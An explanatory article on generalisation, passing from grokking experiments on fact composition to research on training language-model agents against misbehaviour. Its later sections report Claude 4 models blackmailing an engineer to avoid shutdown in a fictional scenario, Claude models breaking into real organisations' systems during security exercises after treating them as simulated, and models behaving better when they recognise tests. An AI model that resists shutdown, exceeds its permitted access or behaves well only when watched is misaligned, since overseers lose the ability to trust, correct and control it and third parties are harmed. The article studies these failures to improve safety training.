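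For the comparison task, the researchers used 1,000 entities with 20 properties each and reserved 10% of the basic facts. The network again generalised late, but this time it also compared entities correctly using the reserved facts.

### Where the network stores its facts

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network looks up each fact. They identified which internal signals affected the answer at different points in training by replacing individual signals with those from a run on a slightly different input and checking whether the answer changed.

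In composition, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass the intermediate answer ("Michelle" in the example) to the upper layers, which look up the second fact. Because information moves through the layers in one direction, the upper layers cannot retrieve facts stored in the lower ones. They need their own copy of any fact that the network uses in the second step.

Training stores a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if the fact appears as the second step of a training example, and the reserved facts never do. Wang and colleagues found that, for reserved facts, the network still produced the correct intermediate answer in the first step but failed at the second because the upper layers did not contain the fact.

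In the comparison task, neither fact depends on the other, so the network can look up both at once in the lower layers. It therefore needs only one copy of each fact, and it can access reserved facts as easily as the rest.

Stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner in composition, as the efficiency account predicts. But weight decay should, if anything, make the network less likely to store a second copy of a fact that no training example uses in the second step, because the copy would need additional weights without reducing the training loss.

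### The ratio of inferred to basic facts

How quickly the network generalised depended strongly on φ, the ratio of two-step training examples to the familiar basic facts behind them. With φ = 18, the network reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalisation was hardly delayed.

Raising φ also makes the training set larger. To separate the effect of φ from that of training set size, Wang and colleagues fixed φ at 9 and varied the size by changing the number of entities. The gap between fitting the training data and generalising, measured in passes over the data, stayed about the same. Accuracy on the reserved facts remained at zero throughout, including in the experiments with higher φ.

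A count of stored facts suggests why. Memorising requires storing all N basic facts and all φN two-step answers, or (1 + φ)N in total. The general circuit needs at most two copies of each basic fact, or 2N, whatever the value of φ. Memorising takes 8.2N at φ = 7.2 and 19N at φ = 18, so weight decay should favour the general circuit more strongly at the higher ratio. Adding entities without changing φ increases N in both totals and leaves their ratio the same.

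Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two findings are compatible. An addition table has a fixed number of symbols, so adding entries puts each number in more training examples, much as raising φ puts each fact in more combinations. Both changes increase how much a model must store to memorise the examples, compared with what the general solution requires. Adding new entities does not have this effect, because the general solution also has to store facts about them.

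When there are few combined examples, researchers can try to create more. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) cites work by Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci that applies data augmentation to multi-step reasoning about real-world facts. However, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, a higher ratio of combined examples for familiar facts did not help with the reserved facts.

### Changing the data or the architecture

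If the storage explanation is right, one way to address the failure in composition is to include each fact as the second step of some training examples, so that the upper layers learn it. This resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, where training examples had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. But it brings those facts into the training distribution and does not help with facts that appear only on their own.

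The other way is to let the upper layers use what the lower layers have stored. Wang and colleagues report that sharing weights between layers improved composition with the reserved facts. They also suggest adding a separate memory that all layers can access.

In a harder version of the comparison task, late generalisation was enough without such changes. The researchers removed the basic facts about the reserved entities and gave the network only some comparisons between these entities and familiar ones. The network had to combine these comparisons to compare two reserved entities. After long training it was 99.3% accurate, and it had inferred most of the missing property values, although it was never directly trained to produce them.

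GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models in 2024, received the facts in their prompts and reached at most 37.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. They had not trained on these facts, and both are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The small network's result shows that long training can teach a network to do more than combine familiar facts in new pairs, provided it can access the relevant information at the point where it needs it.

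## Language-model agents: realistic and varied training against misbehaviour

A language model becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, such as an email account or a code editor, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Developers train their models to behave well, for instance to refuse harmful requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. If most of this training consists of conversations, using the model as an agent is a distribution shift, and good behaviour in chat may not carry over.

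*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the same prompts led to refusals in a text-only chat but to many more violations once the model had tools. Sometimes the model wrote a refusal and called a prohibited tool anyway. The paper attributes this to safety training acting on the text a model writes without directly governing which tools it uses. A test that checks only the model's written answers would miss such cases.

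*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two assumptions behind safety training: that good behaviour carries over from the plain model to the same model with tools, and that it carries over from training situations to real ones. The paper focuses on the first, which it describes as neglected. It cites an experiment in which standard RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. It is unclear how large this difference usually is.

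### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

Claude 4 models, made by the AI company Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this failure and reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools.

The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or whether training had not covered these situations. In the second case, the model would fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and that text includes many stories about AI that end badly. They think this gap in coverage was mainly responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied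 mostly to a character named Claude. Further reinforcement learning also improved a smaller model's behaviour, which counts against the idea that training had rewarded the misbehaviour.

The researchers then tested whether more varied training would help. Their ordinary training environments covered many topics, but most had the same form, with a harmful user request and little or no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They added descriptions of tools to some of these environments and made the system prompts longer and more varied. They didn't change the user's request, and the tools were never useful for it.

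The tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, here by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Models trained partly on the altered environments improved faster on these tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they describe the experiment. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

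This resembles domain randomisation. A harmful request is just as harmful when it comes with a list of tools, and varying that list during training should make the model less likely to associate good behaviour only with plain chat.

### Training on the test scenarios, or on something else

The most direct remedy is to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of new honeypots and compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over the three test scenarios.

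| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots with ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with responses that reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats that advise a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every response in the second row resisted the temptation, but training on them achieved little. The researchers produced the better responses in the next two rows by giving the model extra instructions about values such as honesty and deference to people, which they deleted before training. The model then learned from examples that included reasons why an action was wrong.

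The advice chats contained no tools, and the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. Chat data can therefore improve behaviour in agentic tasks, so the chat format alone does not explain Claude 4's failure. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. (The introduction to the study says that the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%.)

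The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated tests than the models trained on honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two Claude models differ in many other ways, but both comparisons suggest that training on copies of a test can correct a model's behaviour on that test without improving it much elsewhere.

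Safety training in agentic tasks can last through later training. Developers often follow it with training for helpfulness, which can undo some of it in chat models. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the safety gains in its agentic tasks remained after this later stage, although the researchers had expected safety to deteriorate dramatically.

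### Alignment midtraining

Developers can also try to change what a model expects of AI systems before they train it to behave well. Tice and others found that models behaved worse after training on synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, and that documents about well-behaved AI might have the opposite effect. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether such effects also appear in realistic tests. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the later training that prepares a model for use.

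The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI chooses a good action, and another on the same number of documents in which it chooses a bad one. The third version did not go through this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and answering questions. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

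The effect faded as the tests moved away from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems, the version trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents.
- In most of the chat tests, the good and bad documents led to similar behaviour. Both versions did at least as well as the one without midtraining. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples.
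- In agentic tests, the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly. These tests included coding tasks that no program can pass without cheating, and scenarios from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert actions such as secretly breaking rules.

The documents took many forms, including news articles, lectures and film plots, but they described similar scenarios and so similar decisions. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that a different kind of document might work better.

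Studies at Anthropic had more success. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports that midtraining on documents about a model's specification, a statement of how it should behave, substantially reduced agentic misbehaviour. Models that later received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

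OpenAI's experiment left out later alignment training, so it could not have detected the benefit of midtraining if midtraining works mainly by changing what a model learns from that later training. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues measured their large improvement in a blackmail scenario, and blackmail was one of the few chat tests in which OpenAI's good examples led to better behaviour than its bad ones.

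### Randomising the tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, apply domain randomisation to tool use explicitly. They measure whether an agent calls the right tool with the right inputs when something goes wrong, so their study concerns capability failures and not misbehaviour. The benchmark starts from 199 tasks and disturbs them in 22 ways, each based on a documented fault in agent software or on published research. The disturbances fall into four groups:

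- typing errors and rewordings in the user's request or the descriptions of tools;
- extra tools that have the same name as the right one or do something similar;
- misleading names and descriptions, such as a name that suggests a tool is cheap when it is expensive;
- runtime errors, in which the first tool call returns a message such as "timed out".

The researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning. They took an existing recipe with 4,000 undisturbed examples and replaced these with about as many disturbed ones. Runtime errors did not appear in training, so they served as a held-out test. The results, as percentages of correct tool calls and with o4-mini for comparison, were:

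| Test condition | Ordinary training | Randomised training | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 63.8 | 64.3 | 70.9 |
| Typing errors and rewordings | 61.8 | 63.4 | 66.0 |
| Extra tools | 49.5 | 49.6 | 55.2 |
| Misleading names and descriptions | 18.8 | 31.2 | 38.3 |
| Runtime errors (held out) | 32.3 | 41.2 | 43.3 |

Randomisation did not reduce performance on undisturbed tasks. It closed about 27% of the performance gap between undisturbed tasks and those with runtime errors, although the model had never trained on such errors. It did not help with extra tools, even though the model had trained with them.

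The model's accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0% after training only on altered wording and extra tools. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions. Training on the other disturbances therefore produced a little over a third of the larger improvement, and the rest required examples of misleading descriptions.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one model family, runtime errors caused a drop of 29 points in the model with 8 billion weights and 38 points in the model with 32 billion.

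Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. With ordinary training, the model gave up without another tool call in 380 of 1,194 tests with runtime errors. With randomised training, it gave up in about 240, but wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

One of the benchmark's runtime errors is a message that the agent lacks authorisation. An agent gets full credit if it repeats the correct call and none if it gives up. Retrying makes sense for the temporary faults that the benchmark simulates, but an agent that learns from these scores may also do harm by retrying when someone has deliberately denied it access.

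### Generating alignment scenarios and testing the result

Developers could use programs to generate many situations in which an agent might misbehave, much as the CoinRun researchers generated levels. The programs would vary the decision the agent faces, such as whether to hide a mistake, go beyond its instructions or resist being switched off. Varying the decision would supply distinguishing cases, as moving the coin did. The programs would also vary details that should make no difference, such as the company, the available tools and the length of the task. These scenarios might need to be only a small part of training, so they need not cost much.

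The advice experiment suggests that a model can learn from good responses even when it is able to write them itself. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the training examples that then greatly improved its own behaviour. Careful revision produced better responses than the model would have given unaided, and training on them made such responses its usual behaviour.

A trustworthy held-out test is hard to find. If the test scenarios come from the same generator as the training scenarios, they measure only the generalisation gap. If researchers invent stranger scenarios, the model may recognise them as artificial, especially after training on thousands of artificial ones. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell whether broad training has worked.

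Kutasov and colleagues therefore value tests that differ from everything in training. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released Anthropic models trained on the generated honeypots. But a held-out test covers only the failures its designers thought of. A year after the first blackmail results, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

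### How recognising a test distorts the result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test or some other artificial environment. A robot arm's policy does not behave better because it has identified the simulator as a safety test, but a language model might. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations it takes to be real and a share s of those it takes to be artificial. If it takes a share q of the test scenarios to be artificial, the test measures a misbehaviour rate of

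m = q · s + (1 − q) · r.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that seem real and never in those it recognises as tests. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 50% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2%, although the model behaves no better in situations that seem real. OpenAI notes this confound in its midtraining study. Documents about AI alignment may have made its models better at recognising tests instead of better behaved, and OpenAI did not measure which.

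More realistic tests reduce q, so the measured rate comes closer to r. But a model may also behave worse when it takes a situation to be artificial, because it assumes that nobody can come to harm. A test then overstates how often it would misbehave in situations it recognises as real. What matters in use is how often it takes a real situation for an artificial one. If that share is e, the misbehaviour rate in use is

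e · s + (1 − e) · r.

If r is zero, s is 60% and e is 5%, the model misbehaves in 3% of real situations, even though it never misbehaves when it knows a situation is real.

### Real systems that models treated as simulated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports real cases of this error, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models often treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. At the time, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on false information.

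In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised that judgement. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

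To measure how realism affects behaviour, the researchers restarted the recorded runs at chosen points with altered evidence. The three models they studied responded differently:

- At one decision point, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside its permitted environment in about 45% of them. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from carrying out its original plan.
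- An internal research model backed away in 5.5% of replays. When the researchers made the target look fictitious, it never did. When they inserted a statement into the model's own reasoning that the target was real, it always did.
- Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was real, and further evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of unaltered replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of what remained was reading without changing anything.

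Realism therefore has no fixed effect that researchers could subtract from a test result. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on whether it had permission. The replays also began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, which may have made the models more likely to continue.

Anthropic also recreated the circumstances in a simulation. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

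This doesn't necessarily mean that r is close to zero for the newer models, because the formula assumes that a model first forms a belief about its situation and then acts on it. In the real incident, the order may have been partly reversed. The researchers interrupted the recording at different points and asked Mythos 5 about the effects of its actions. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. Later in the run this fell to about 15%, although evidence that the systems were real had continued to accumulate.

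### Training in simulations and training to stop

Training in simulations may have contributed to the mistake. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulated, so models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was not real, which was true in training. Training can therefore leave this assumption uncorrected, and it can then cause harm in real use, much as the walking robots' policies could rely on errors in their simulator. Anthropic did not establish that simulated training caused the mistake, and the behaviour became rarer during Mythos 5's training.

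Greater realism alone may not solve the problem. Security exercises commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic noted in July, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that a system is real. As simulations become more realistic, a model can infer less from appearances. It would be safer for the model to behave equally well in real and simulated systems, so training has to penalise reckless actions in simulations too.

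Anthropic has built training environments for this purpose. In one type, the developers take an ordinary task, make it impossible with a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. These tasks give a model that keeps trying less reward than one that stops, whereas in most other training it gets at least as much.

To test the effect of these alignment environments, the researchers continued training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and included more of them. They then measured biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average score was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after training with the additional environments and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The environments may not explain the whole difference from the released version, because that version also trained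 with a new penalty for unnecessary questions. Because the scenarios were simulated, the models may also have recognised them as tests.

Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it trained Mythos 5. It left them out of the version it released, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Its employees found the released version much more usable, and alignment tests at the time showed it doing only slightly worse, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and no longer thinks the environments were a major cause of the laziness. None of its tests before release had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a security exercise that had no permitted solution.
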